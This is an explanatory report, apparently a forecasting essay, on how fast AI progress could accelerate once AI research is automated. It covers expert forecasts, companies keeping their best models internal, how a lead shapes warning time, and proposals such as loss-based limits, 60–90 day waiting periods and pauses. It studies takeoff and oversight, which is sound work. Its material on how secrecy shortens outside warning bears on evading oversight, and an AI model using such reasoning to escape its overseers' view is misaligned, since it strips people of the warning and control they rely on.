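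Participants in the pilot also forecast what would happen if AI outperformed people on open-ended research projects lasting a month. Under that condition, the superforecasters' median rose from 8% to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, from 20% to 20.5%. The pilot had so few participants that a few different answers could have changed these medians considerably. The forecasts also predate the acceleration of 2026, so they show what people expected earlier more than what to expect over the next two years.

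Cotra's forecast depends on whether the acceleration continues. If progress stays at twice the old pace, the next year will bring what used to take two years. If it starts at twice the old pace and the pace then doubles every six months, the year will bring about 4.3 years of progress at the old pace, or about 10.8 if the pace doubles every three months. A single measured doubling isn't enough to tell which of these will happen. Cotra's extrapolation therefore shows how short takeoff could be, but the evidence doesn't show that a takeoff that short is the most likely outcome.

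*AI 2027* revised its forecasts in November 2026, after METR's assessment. Its model lets each improvement in AI speed up the next. In 2025, Forethought roughly estimated a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion faster than the typical path in the original *AI 2027* forecast.

The 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 disagreed on dates. Those at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through small improvements, while academics more often expected to need a conceptual breakthrough. Sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Eleven people mentioned limits on compute and five mentioned limits on data, but only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could keep improving itself.

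The split between company and university researchers is hard to interpret. Company researchers see unreleased models and have watched earlier objections fail, but people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join those companies. The interviews are better evidence of which bottlenecks researchers worry about than of when takeoff will happen.

### Smooth inside a company, abrupt outside

Progress can look gradual to a company's own researchers and sudden to everyone else. Suppose a company uses each model internally for six months before selling it. If AI progress becomes twice as fast, customers will be behind the researchers by what used to be a year of progress, and if it becomes ten times as fast, they will be behind by what used to be five years. If the company then released its newest model immediately, customers would see that five-year jump in one day, even though no step inside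 the company had been unusually large.

Many of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected this kind of secrecy. Only a fifth of those with a clear view expected companies to release models capable of AI research. The most common reason they gave was competition, since selling such a model would help rivals improve their own. Another was a shortage of chips. One participant suggested that $100,000 of compute might do AI research worth $1 million in salaries, which would make selling access unattractive.

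There are also strong reasons to release good models. Ten participants pointed out that companies need revenue and investment, and some expected governments to intervene. A company could sell a smaller model trained on its best model's answers. Customers would then see steady improvement but still underestimate what the company could do.

The order in which companies automate jobs can have the same effect. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (Paleka, 2025) argues that every leading company is mainly trying to automate AI research, and has little reason to automate other jobs except to raise or earn money. Because AI research gets constant attention, its automation should proceed fairly steadily. Once AI research is automated, companies can quickly apply much better AI to everything else. A teacher or novelist would therefore experience a more abrupt change than an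 AI researcher.

Paleka expects a year or two in which public models perform far below their potential at work unrelated to AI research. Patel's complaint that GPT-6 can't replace his video editor fits this prediction, but it also fits the simpler explanation that video editing is harder to check and therefore harder to train models to do. If video editing has merely been a low priority, AI could learn it soon after companies turn to it, but if it is hard to train, faster AI research might not help as quickly.

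### Leads and warning time

Faster progress makes a lead of a few months more valuable. The next table shows how long the progress made in a three-month lead would have taken at the old rate. It also shows how long AI would take to reach a dangerous ability that would be two years away at the old rate.

| Path | Value of a three-month lead | Time until the dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Bottlenecks hold the pace at 1.5 times the old one | 4.5 months | 16 months |
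| Pace stays at twice the old one | 6 months | 12 months |
| Pace starts at twice the old one and doubles every six months | 20 months, after one year | 7.5 months |
| Pace stays at ten times the old one | 30 months | 2.4 months |
| One discovery brings a jump of two years | At least 2 years, until rivals copy it | None after the discovery |

Warning time is much longer on the compounding path than on the tenfold path because the pace starts low, but each warning would be shorter than the one before. A government that needed six months to respond could have just enough time after the first warning but too little after the second.

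Automating research first may widen a company's lead only temporarily. In Forethought's median case, three months after automating its research, a company that began three months ahead of a rival on the same path leads by about 1.1 years of progress at the old rate. The gap grows to about 1.3 years after six months, then shrinks to 0.8 after one year and 0.2 after two, because the leader nears the limits of software and slows down first. To stay far ahead, the leader would have to turn its temporary advantage into something lasting, such as more chips.

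Secrecy would help it do so, because rivals couldn't train on the answers of a model that only the company can use. Secrecy also gives everyone else less warning. For example, Anthropic's public releases alone would have shown less of its acceleration.

Independent evaluators inside the companies could restore some of this warning. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and he wants a law requiring them at every leading AI company. They could see a gradual acceleration before customers do, but they would be much less useful against the obscure new design that Byrnes expects.

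### Limits on the pace of development

Several AI leaders now want to slow progress. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss curve partly to give companies a common measurement for this purpose, even though it showed competitors where OpenAI stood. Under his proposal, a company would have to reach a safety milestone before crossing each limit.

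An important advantage of basing a limit on loss rather than training compute is that loss reflects gains in efficiency. If a rule capped training runs at their present size, a company could still make its methods ten times as efficient and train a much better model. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes prefers loss to compute for this reason, but isn't sure that loss is the right measure.

The faster loss falls, the less time companies have before they reach a fixed limit. Suppose they set a limit at a loss 0.05 below OpenAI's current level. At the rate that Cotra and Denain found for 2022 to 2025, OpenAI would take more than two years to reach it. At the rate since February 2026, it would take less than four months. Companies would therefore need to start the safety work for the next limit well before they approached it.

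Kaplan wants to work with other companies on shared measurements, but he warns that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The clearest is that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss would have allowed the whole gain from GPT-4o to o3. Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed raised the more general problem that a more precisely defined threshold may be further from the danger it stands for. Many of them favored requirements to report progress over fixed limits.

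Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days after developing a much more capable model before using it to improve later ones. A government agency could extend the wait. This rule would directly limit how short each round of the feedback loop could be, whatever measure of capability people use.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time such waiting periods would gain. Anthropic has said it will experiment with a 14-day period.

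| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. Those for the longer period also assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers even small improvements. A company that could avoid the rule by releasing many slightly better models would lose less time.

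In the model, delaying one pretraining run by six weeks would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because researchers would keep working during the delay and could start the run with better methods. A waiting period has a larger effect because it keeps the best AI model from being used in research and applies again to each new one.

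Lifland doubts that a few months would be enough. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to build superintelligence safely, and he would rather pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes starting with a temporary, mandatory pause on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and people would lose the benefits of the technology.

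The size of the lead matters to both positions. If the three-month lag of the best Chinese open-weight model reflects the true gap between the two countries, American companies could go through one waiting period of 60 to 90 days and still be ahead. If every new model had to wait and Chinese companies followed no such rule, the lead could disappear after two or three models.
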